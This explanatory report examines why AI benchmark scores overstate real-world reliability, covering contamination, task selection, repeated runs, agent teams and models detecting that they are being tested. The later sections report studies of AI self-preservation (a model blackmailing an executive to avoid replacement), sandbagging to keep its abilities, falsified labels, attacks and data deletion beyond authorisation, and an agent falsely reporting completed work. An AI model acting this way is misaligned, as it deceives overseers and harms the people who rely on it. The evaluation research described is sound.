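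*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduced Thinkingbox, a set of simulated workplaces in which agents handle requests for five kinds of business, each with its own rules, records and tools. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, completed 82% of the tasks for an online shop but only 41% of those for a bank's internal IT desk, so its failure rate more than tripled. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed 81% of the shop tasks but 50% of those for hotel and travel bookings.

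Li and colleagues suggest that models are more familiar with the standard procedures of online shops than with those of banks. The bank's tasks may also be harder, since they take more actions on average and the bank's rules are more than three times as long. Either way, a bank that relied on the shop's figure would have badly underestimated how often the agent fails.

Munitions tests similarly differ from real use, because the Norwegian test range has firm, bare ground. But engineers understand why mud is worse than gravel for an impact fuze, so they can guess which conditions to try next. AI is less predictable. Bengio and colleagues call its abilities "jagged" because leading systems do well at some difficult tasks and fail at others that look easier. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) adds that testing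 time is limited, so a system will very probably meet combinations of demands that nobody tested. Testers can therefore use examples from the place where the system will work to remove the shifts they know about, but not the rest.

A system's stated confidence might warn users that it is operating in unfamiliar conditions, though it did the opposite in the Air Force case. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study of 15 models, found that recent models' confidence matched their average success more closely than earlier models' did. On one of the study's two benchmarks, however, confidence had become no better at distinguishing successes from failures, and for some of the newest models it had become worse.

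### Questions the model has already seen

Language models learn from text, much of it from the internet, where benchmark questions and answers also appear. Researchers call a benchmark contaminated if its material gets into the training data. The model may then score well by recalling answers it could not have worked out.

According to *Excess Separability* (2026), contaminated training data may contain the exact test question, a paraphrase, the document the question came from, or a discussion of the benchmark, and each raises scores to a different degree. The paper also describes work by Magar and Schwartz, who distinguished memorising a question from benefiting from it. A model can memorise a test question without answering it any differently.

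*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) measured contamination in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. A search for matching text flagged 13.8% of a sample of 513 questions. The rate in philosophy was 66.7%, but that is probably only six of nine questions, since the sample had about nine per subject. The researchers estimated that contamination raised accuracy by 3 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the group of subjects.

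Simple arithmetic gives a similar result. Suppose a model would answer 70% of the questions correctly without having seen them, and answers every contaminated question correctly. Its score rises by 13.8% of the remaining 30 points, to about 74%, and its failure rate falls from 30% to 26%. Contamination on this scale distorts the score, but it could not produce anything close to the tenfold gap for the M85. If most of a benchmark had leaked, the effect could be much larger.

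A text search works only if researchers can see the training data, which they usually can't, and it misses paraphrases. So they also look for signs of memory in a model's behaviour:

- They can hide one of the answer options and ask the model to supply it. Someone who merely knows the subject should rarely reproduce the exact wording of a wrong answer.
- They can compare how probable the model finds the questions in their published order and in a shuffled order. A preference for the published order suggests that the model has seen the file, though this test misses questions that leaked one at a time.
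- They can reword the questions and see whether accuracy falls.

These methods can disagree widely. In the MMLU study, the hidden-option test flagged 72.5% of questions on average, five times the rate of the text search. Part of the difference may come from near misses. DeepSeek-R1 partly reconstructed the hidden option for 76.6% of the questions but never recalled one exactly. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that some questions also have a pattern that helps a model guess the missing option.

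Rewording test questions is also an imperfect way to measure memorisation. Accuracy on 100 MMLU questions fell by an average of 7 points when they were reworded to refer to things indirectly, and by nearly 20 points in law and in ethics. But *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) points out that rewording also turns some wrong answers into right ones, which memorisation can't explain. Part of the drop therefore probably comes from a general sensitivity to wording. That is still a reliability problem, since users won't phrase their questions as the benchmark does.

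*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) also compares results on original and reworded questions. It does this question by question because newer models are both more capable and more likely to have seen an old benchmark, and a comparison between models would mix up the two effects. Its title states the main finding. Contamination may therefore matter little to a buyer who only wants to know which model is best, but a buyer who wants to know how often the model will fail gets an estimate that is too low.

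Contamination has no counterpart in munitions, because a bomblet can't learn from earlier tests. It is also one of the easier causes to remove. Filtering the training data is not enough, since *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that deleting exact copies still leaves paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions. New questions work better, though only until they circulate too. In the fine-grained benchmark study, three recent models showed fewer signs of contamination on newly generated problems than on three existing benchmarks.

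### Tasks that are easy to score

A program can score a task only if the task has a clear goal and a result the program can check. Many real requests have neither. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* argues that most benchmarks use clean data and unambiguous tasks, while military decisions involve uncertainty and an enemy trying to deceive.

Benchmark designers deliberately choose tasks that are solvable, verifiable and well specified. Bercovich (2026) recommends this in *Good Benchmarks*, a guide based on work for the Terminal Bench benchmark. Li and colleagues removed tasks with ambiguous goals or unverifiable outcomes, and those in which agents repeatedly failed to end the conversation. *DuMateBench* (2026) starts from real users' sessions but keeps only tasks that are well specified, solvable and possible to score independently. *Exploring Autonomous Agents*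 (2025) leaves out user interface design, which is hard to score by program. It also leaves out any task that no agent could solve, which directly raises the success rate.

Leaving out tasks on unreachable websites can greatly raise measured reliability. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for someone, keeps 74 tasks and leaves out 20. Of those 20, 15 involved websites that blocked automated access, did not load or were otherwise unreachable. An agent that completes 80% of the 74 tasks would have a success rate of about 67% if its users also asked for those 15 and it failed them all. Some of the sites might work from a user's own computer, so the true effect could be smaller.

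*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) traced seven recorded failures, 4.7% of the total, to broken tasks. Some of these tasks sent the agent to a dead search engine or to a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated visitors out. There is good reason to leave such tasks out of a comparison between models, since the agent isn't to blame for failing them. But a user whose agent gets stuck at a CAPTCHA still doesn't get the job done.

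Selection also affects what kinds of work benchmarks cover and how big the tasks are. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) found that many areas of work appear underrepresented in agent benchmarks. In software, the SWE-bench Verified problems that METR sent to maintainers needed changes of about 17 lines on average, while the tasks in METR's smaller 2025 study needed more than 500.

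What the scoring program checks can matter even more than which tasks it scores. Thinkingbox compares the business's records at the end of each task with what they should contain. Li and colleagues examined 121,680 runs by 12 models and found that the agents succeeded in 34% of them by this measure. But two-thirds of the failed runs ended cleanly, after at least one change to the records and with no error in the last tool response. A check that looked only for those signs could have reported a success rate of up to 79%.

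Scoring errors can also lower a score, and the same benchmark may contain errors that raise scores and errors that lower them. OpenAI had recommended the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, partly because the older benchmark was contaminated. It later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests rejected correct work or enforced requirements missing from the instructions, while others accepted incomplete work.

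By then the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, even a model that solved every sound task must have passed about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. Weak tests would explain many of these passes. In other cases the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or seen the original code in training.

Armies had a similar reason for testing on flat, bare ground, where duds are easy to find and count. AI testers can reduce this problem, at greater cost, by including vague requests and blocked websites and by paying people to judge the results, as METR did with its maintainers.

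### Running the same task again

Many tests run each task once, but a company may give an agent much the same task every day. If each run has a 90% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance that eight runs all succeed is only 43% (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43).

That calculation is correct only if the agent is equally likely to succeed on every task. If it instead always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the other 10%, its average is still 90%, but 90% of tasks also succeed eight times out of eight. In general, the share of tasks that succeed k times in a row is the average of pᵏ over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. Researchers call this share pass^k ("pass hat k").

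| How a 90% average arises | Same task, all 8 runs succeed | Same task, at least 1 of 8 succeeds | 8 different tasks all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 43% | Over 99.9% | 43% |
| Half always succeed, half succeed 80% of the time | 58% | Over 99.9% | 43% |
| Nine-tenths always succeed, one-tenth always fail | 90% | 90% | 43% |

The last column doesn't change because someone who picks eight tasks at random has a 10% chance of failure on each, whatever the cause. The pattern matters to people who repeat a task or retry it after a failure.

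Real agents differ greatly in this respect. Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times with 18 models, including these four.

| Model | Average success | Tasks that always succeeded | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, so a test that ran each task once could hardly have distinguished them. Yet GPT-6 Astra completed 231 tasks every time and Kimi-K3 only 68. Kimi-K3 completed more tasks at least once, all but 31 of them.

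Which of the two is more useful depends on the work. If someone can recognise a failure and safely try again, Kimi-K3 will eventually complete more tasks. Retrying doesn't help if the agent has already refunded the wrong customer. For routine work, an agent that always fails on the same tasks may be easier to manage, because once its owner has found out which tasks those are, they can give them to a person. Prunty and colleagues argue that a system whose failures follow identifiable demands can be more usable than one with a higher score and erratic failures.

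Many agents can be unreliable on the same kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of analytical work, gave agents three attempts at each task. In one of its three classes of task, 11 of 13 agents got no task right on all three attempts, and the best agent got only 11% of tasks right on all three.

Other failures seem close to random. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the researchers ran each task five times and, where a model allowed it, turned off the setting that deliberately varies its answers. Results still differed between runs because of tiny rounding differences and changes in server load. The researchers scored consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that succeeds in four out of five runs on each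 task scores only 0.36. Consistency remained low across all 15 models, including the newest, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

AI failures tend to cluster by task, much as dud bomblets cluster by shell, so a large number of trials can provide less information than the same number of independent trials would. The comparison is imperfect because a bomblet can be tested only once.

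Repeated runs remove most of this problem. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) proposes them and uses a similar division into tasks that agents solve always, sometimes and never. However, 20 runs take about 20 times as much computing as one, and even 20 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

### Long tasks

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot repair mistakes completes a 50-step task only about 60% of the time, because the success rates of the steps multiply. To complete 90% of such tasks, it would need to get about 99.8% of the steps right. A test of short tasks can therefore make an agent look much more reliable than it will be on long ones.

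If the agent notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its success rate over 50 steps rises to about 78%. Reliability on long tasks thus depends heavily on recovering from mistakes, which Bengio and colleagues say leading systems still struggle to do.

Thinkingbox supports this. Averaged over the models, about 80% of failures involved a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover. This figure may overstate the importance of these problems, because failures with several causes went into this category first. In one case, a newly promoted employee asked for more access to an internal system. The software rejected the change because he already had read-only access. The agent should have removed the old access first, but it told him that it had updated his access and ended the conversation.

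However, task length alone is a poor guide to how often agents fail. In Thinkingbox, booking tasks needed the most actions, 8.8 on average, and models completed about 40% of them. Insurance tasks needed only 4.7 actions, but models completed 33%. The difficulty of each step evidently varies a lot between kinds of work, so a forecast that assumes the same success rate for every step can be very misleading.

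Similarly, a munition can fail at the gun, the shell or the bomblet. For tasks that last minutes or hours, developers can remove this difference between tests and real use by running the whole task in the test. This is harder for work that takes weeks, because they would have to delay the release to see how it turned out.

### Different tools and users

An agent's surroundings in the field also differ from those in a test. Tools fail, websites block the agent, and people phrase requests in unexpected ways. In separate experiments, the Princeton researchers made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, changed the names and formats the tools used, and reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

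They found that most models coped well with failing tools and changed formats. Rewording caused more trouble, and its effect varied a lot between models, although the newest showed modest improvements. This is surprising, since rewording seems the mildest of the three. Every agent will also encounter it in real use, because customers phrase the same request in different ways.

The results with failing tools were better than those from Thinkingbox, probably because an agent can deal with many technical faults by trying again, whereas the employee's request for access needed a different plan. A test that includes only simple faults gives little evidence of how well an agent recovers from harder ones, much as the Norwegian trial hardly tested the M85's backup.

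Simulated users are another source of overconfidence. In Thinkingbox, a small language model plays the customer and is told to be patient, keep to one goal and use only the facts it has. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real users misremember facts, change their minds and become uncooperative when things go wrong. The simulated customers hold back some details until the agent asks, which is more realistic than giving everything at the start. But as the Oxford trial showed, real people may still leave out details that matter.

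Differences in tools, permissions and users between tests and real use resemble a change of gun, propellant charge or crew. Testers can reduce these differences by giving the agent the tools and permissions it will have in the field and by recruiting real people as users.

### Teams of agents

Companies increasingly divide a job among several agents, but developers mostly test how one agent behaves with one user. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model that behaves well alone also behaves well in a team. They asked either a single agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In the team, a manager agent split the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent. All nine used the same model.

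The agents had to choose between safety and cost because no program could meet both of their goals. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000, sending a patient home cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching the required 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient, while staying within the budget would mean treating no more than 14.

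Teams of AI agents often put lower cost ahead of catching sepsis cases. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote the program than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only 5 and 1 for the remaining two. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result from a single agent therefore doesn't predict how a team will behave, and neither does a good result from a team on a different task.

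Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who each leave an emergency to someone else. Coding agents in teams mostly kept to their own part. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they found it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

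This is good evidence for the explanation but doesn't prove it. The analysis shows an association, and it relies on another AI model's judgments of what the agents did, based on their records. On the news task, the same behaviour clearly explained part of the gap for only one model. The researchers also chose two tasks on which earlier work had found a gap, so other tasks may show a smaller one. Because the goals conflicted, the teams' programs generally saved money by missing more patients, so the result is more about which risks a team accepts than whether it can do the work.

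Having agents review each other's work left most of the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some of the more capable models on the sepsis task. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification first and to make one coding agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent.

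Testing a single agent is a little like testing a bomblet without its shell, because both tests leave out the rest of the system. A team of agents may fail even when each one completes its own part correctly, because nobody checks the whole. The product rule for chains doesn't cover this kind of failure. A company that already knows how it will organise the team can test it better by running that team on complete jobs before release.

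### Changes after release

A test that matches the conditions of real use can still go out of date when those conditions change. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* mentions databases that move, tools that change their formats and software libraries that receive updates. The researchers tested some format changes but did not follow any agent over time, so they can't say whether or how quickly reliability declines in practice.

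Munitions also change after their first test, as the M85's burning delay may have done, and this is one reason for stockpile surveillance. The owner of an AI agent could similarly keep a set of private tasks and rerun them after every update to the model or its tools.

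## What happens when an AI system can tell that it is being tested?

Some products can detect when they are being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during those tests. The cars met the standard in the laboratory, but EPA, the US environmental regulator, reports in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* that they emitted up to 40 times the limit for nitrogen oxides in normal driving. The American authorities' first accusation, described in *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* from CARB, California's air regulator, covered four-cylinder cars from model years 2009 to 2015.

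In a laboratory test, the car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers and nobody turns the steering wheel. The software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. Repeating the test would have produced the same good result each time.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by driving the cars around California with portable instruments that measured emissions on the road. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them, but the recall helped little. The company admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next models without an explanation.

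Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can come to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because developers train it on tasks that a grader scores, and thinking about the grader can raise its score. During a stage of training that aimed only at capability, before any safety training, OpenAI's o3 model came to reason more about how it would be graded. OpenAI calls this reasoning "metagaming" and found that it increased across tests of conduct, tests of ability and games.

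### Telling, saying and acting

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test. It is easy to confuse with two further claims, that the model says so and that it behaves differently as a result. A little algebra shows why the difference matters. Suppose a model recognises a share a of test runs as tests, and mistakes a share b of real uses for tests. Its failure rate is x when it takes the situation to be real and y when it takes it to be a test. If nothing else differs, the failure rate in the field exceeds the rate in the test by

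(a − b) × (x − y)

There is no gap if the model cannot tell testing from deployment (a = b), or if its belief about which one it is in makes no difference to what it does (x = y). What the model says is not in the formula and matters only as evidence about these quantities.

### Can models tell?

The simplest way to find out whether a model can recognize a test is to show it a transcript and ask whether it came from one. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human comparison group and 0.5 for guessing. Both people and models found tests easier to spot in transcripts of agents at work than in chats. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a benchmark for this ability.

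A model that can tell a test from real use when asked may never consider the question otherwise. So researchers also train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models, with an AUC above 0.7 in each. This may not mean that the models recognized the tests, because test prompts tend to be tidier than real ones, and a probe may detect the tidiness even if the model infers nothing from it.

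Larger models seem to be better at detecting tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that detection improved with model size, following a power law.

### What do models say?

Sometimes a model remarks on a test without being asked. In 2024 Anthropic hid a sentence about pizza toppings in unrelated documents and asked Claude 3 Opus to find it. The model found it and added that someone had probably put it there as a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites this case, along with a finding that a later model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, could often identify the exact purpose of a test of its conduct.

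Developers now count such remarks, usually by having another model read the written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives rates for artificial scenarios that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, built to provoke deception and sabotage. It also gives rates for a rerun of 54,218 past coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, with simulated tools.

| Setting | Model | Share that voiced awareness of a test |
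|---|---|---|
| Apollo's scenarios | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's scenarios | GPT-6 Astra, same reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| Apollo's scenarios | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| Rerun coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Rerun coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| The original coding tasks | Several models | 0.76% |

Astra voiced awareness of being tested more than four times as often in Apollo's scenarios as in the rerun tasks, so a model's rate is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it. The last row is hard to compare with the one above it because other models produced the original work, and nobody knows how often Astra would have mentioned being tested in that work.

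Evaluation awareness seems to be increasing. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such awareness significantly more than the company's earlier models did. For Google, the nearest equivalent is the Gemini 2.5 Pro result above, but it measures whether the model can tell when asked, not how often it says so unprompted.

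A model can be aware that it is being tested far more often than it says so. Anthropic looked for both spoken and internal signs of this awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, and *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results, breaks them down by turn (one step in a conversation).

| Signs of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| Internal only | 6.5% |
| Spoken only | 0.8% |
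| Both | 0.3% |

Internal signs of test awareness appeared in 6.8% of turns, and in about 96% of those turns the model's output didn't mention being tested. The internal method also missed nearly three-quarters of the turns in which the output did mention it. The two measures overlap about four times as often as they would by chance, so they are related, but neither is a good check on the other. Because a conversation has many turns, the share of transcripts with internal signs was higher, at about 29%.

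### Does it change what they do?

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Opus 4 controlled a fictional company's email and had the means to blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. The researchers asked the model to consider first whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that the situation was a test.

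That is a large difference, but the model formed its own belief about whether it was being tested, so some other feature of a run might have influenced both the belief and the choice. If the belief accounts for the whole difference, and the model would mistake 1% of real cases for tests, the formula gives these results.

| Test runs recognised as tests | Blackmail rate in the test | Rate in the field | Field rate ÷ test rate |
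|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.2% | 54.6% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 30.8% | 54.6% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 11.4% | 54.6% | 4.8 |
| 100% | 6.5% | 54.6% | 8.4 |

If a model recognises half of its tests, the measured failure rate is a bit more than half the rate in the field. To produce anything like the M85's tenfold gap, a model has to recognise nearly all of them, as Volkswagen's software did.

To find out whether a model behaves differently because it believes it is being tested, researchers have to change that belief themselves. Schoen and colleagues (2025) did so in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint project of Apollo and OpenAI. They had trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of such actions had dropped from 13% to 0.4%. They then intervened on the model's written reasoning. Making the model more aware of being tested reduced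 covert actions, and making it less aware increased them, so the researchers could not rule out that awareness explained part of the drop.

A cruder way to change a model's belief about whether it is being tested is to tell it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model whose output contains a particular marker more often when the prompt looks like a test. Adding a line saying that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero on every dataset. Adding a line saying that the model was deployed had much less effect, probably because someone can still evaluate a deployed model. Changing the model's internal activity directly also worked, though less well than the prompts. The experiment shows that wording can switch such a behaviour on and off, but the marker is harmless, and the size of the effect is of little use for predicting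 how an ordinary model's conduct would change.

Anthropic has combined the two approaches. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how the company finds the internal signs of awareness and then suppresses them to see whether the model acts differently. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

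Awareness of being tested can change a model's behaviour, sometimes a lot, but the size of the effect in one scenario poorly predicts its size in another. The blackmail scenario is extreme, and most requests give a model no comparable incentive to misbehave.

### How much doubt does this cast on Astra's results?

GPT-6 Astra's test results improved sharply while its awareness of being tested rose. In an Apollo scenario where the model labels data for research on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra often voiced awareness of being tested and there had been little time for testing.

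Spoken test awareness alone cannot explain why Astra failed so much less often than Sol. If Astra had recognised 50.6% of these runs as tests and behaved perfectly in all of them, its failure rate in the remaining runs would be 0.34%, still about a hundredth of Sol's. For that rate to match Sol's, Astra would have had to recognise more than 99.5% of the runs. It voiced awareness far less often than that, but Apollo's figures do not rule out that it silently recognised that many.

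A similar dispute concerns OpenAI's honeypot test, which gives a model a very hard hacking task with a tempting but unauthorised target nearby. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra never went beyond the authorised target, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the set-up is contrived and that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the runs. This objection is a fair reason to discount Astra's 0% rate. However, OpenAI found that Astra mostly wondered whether the task was deliberately impossible, while Sol also reasoned about how the honeypot had been built. Sol's suspicion evidently didn't stop it from going beyond the authorised target nearly half the time.

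The rerun coding tasks provide a more direct check. Across all of them, Astra had 53% fewer serious violations, such as deleting cloud data without asking, than Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had said it might be in a test, the reduction was about 57%, so Astra's advantage on these tasks doesn't depend on the runs in which it voiced that suspicion. The counts are small, with 34 serious violations flagged for Astra and 73 for Sol, and this check also can't detect awareness that a model doesn't voice.

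GPT-6.2 Astra showed more awareness of being tested than GPT-6 Astra, yet it scored about the same on most tests of conduct and more often failed to mention known obstacles when it reported on its work. If awareness reliably produced good behaviour, we would expect higher scores. Mowshowitz concludes, more pessimistically, that the models are getting worse, because their scores have stayed level while the tests have become more misleading. Both readings fit the data, since nobody has published how GPT-6.2 Astra behaves when its awareness is suppressed.

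### When awareness makes a system look worse

A model may also behave worse in a test because it thinks the test is simulated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, put Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked software projects that were not part of the exercise. It often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had recognized the simulation, the 12% figure would overstate how often it would attack real projects.

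But models can be wrong about whether they are being tested. AISI noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly declared parts of their surroundings simulated and then gone beyond their instructions. In the formula, b is not zero, and x may be lower than y. A model that is careless in tests and sometimes mistakes real use for a test will be careless in the field too, though less often.

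In the same exercise, the attacks fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500 when AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits. A small difference in instructions can therefore change a test's result thirtyfold, and a tester who attributes every surprising result to evaluation awareness may overlook a simpler cause like this one.

### Conduct and ordinary task success

Nearly all of this evidence concerns whether a model deceives, sabotages or exceeds its authority. Reliability at ordinary work is different, because recognising a coding benchmark doesn't make a model a better programmer, and the model was presumably already trying to solve the problem. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's findings on Claude Fable 5, reports hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of training episodes in coding settings where cheating the grader was a particular risk. This awareness mainly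 affected how the model presented its work, not the code.

The largest measured effect on task success lowers test scores. In 2024, Meinke and colleagues at Apollo gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test along with documents describing the consequences of its score. The model got 99% right when a high score had no bad consequences, and 34% when the documents said that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. A test like that understates what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues worry that developers could therefore miss a dangerous ability before release, but an understated score cannot explain why a product would disappoint its users.

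Awareness could still inflate a score if the model used it to work out what the grader checks and satisfied that instead of the request. METR's maintainers rejected many changes that had passed automatic tests, but weak tests let poor work through whether or not the model knows it is being tested. Evaluation awareness therefore seems likely to explain little of the gap in ordinary reliability so far, though it could explain much more of any gap in conduct.

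### More realistic tests

After the Volkswagen scandal, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped relying only on laboratory tests. NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reports that the agency told manufacturers it would add tests to look for software like Volkswagen's. Road tests work well for cars because a car on a road is in real use, and a few extra kilometres of exhaust do little harm. But nobody can safely test an AI agent in real use to see whether it will attack a real company.

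AI testers instead try to make the simulation harder to recognise. To check its rerun coding tasks, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It wrongly chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but a more capable model may do better. OpenAI also found that models reasoned about grading and oversight almost equally often in the simulation and in real use. This is reassuring, although it seems at odds with the much larger difference in the narrower measure of evaluation awareness.

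Realistic tests are hardest to build for the situations that worry people most, because those situations rarely occur in ordinary use. Anthropic had many scenarios meant to tempt a model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime, but they were all variations on three stories. It decided not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often said that it was in a test (quoted in Willison, 2025). Because the scenarios were so similar, Anthropic expected that the model had suspected a test even when it did not say so. OpenAI similarly suggests treating tests in which models reason about grading much like contaminated tests.

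Testers do not always need to discard such results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that a task may arouse suspicion by its nature. If an agent would be just as suspicious of the same high-stakes request in real use, a and b are equal and the test remains a fair guide. Testers should therefore compare suspicion in the test with suspicion in the field, rather than try to eliminate it. They cannot make this comparison for tasks that nobody yet gives to AI systems.

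## Who tests AI systems, and what do they gain from a high score?

Developers test their own models and choose which results to publish, so a published score can be too high even if nobody has falsified a measurement. A developer may publish the best of several results, or use a test set-up that suits its model. Outside testers catch some of these problems, but they mostly depend on developers for access and mostly study severe risks, not how often a model fails at ordinary work.

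### The best of ten scores

Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model, and each would answer 80% of all questions of some kind correctly. Each variant takes a test of 500 questions. Chance alone spreads their scores around 80%, with a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

If the variants make their errors independently, the highest of the ten scores will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, so the developer can expect a best score of nearly 83%. Each of the ten scores is measured honestly, and their average is a good estimate of the true value. But if the developer publishes only the best one, the failure rate appears to be about 17% when it is really 20%.

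| Variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, 500 questions | Same, 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 points | 0.3 points |
| 10 | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 27 | 3.6 points | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 4.5 points | 1.4 points |

These figures are probably too high for variants of one model, which tend to miss the same questions. If the correlation between their scores is 0.75, the excess is half as large, about 1.4 points for ten variants on 500 questions.

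The variants may also differ in ability, in which case choosing the best score partly selects a better model. If ability varies as much as luck does, the best of ten will score about 3.9 points above the average variant, with half of that lead due to ability and half to luck. Retesting the winner on new questions would remove the half due to luck.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors enter a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operator, Arena, uses the votes to estimate each model's strength. On its scale, a model that leads another by d points should win a share of their contests equal to

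1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 10 points means winning 51% of the time, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately tested many model variants on Chatbot Arena and published the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, it counted 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. It found none from academic laboratories.

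The researchers could not see how the private variants had scored, so they don't know how much Meta or Google gained. Instead, they experimented by entering two identical copies of a small model from Cohere, where several of them work. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

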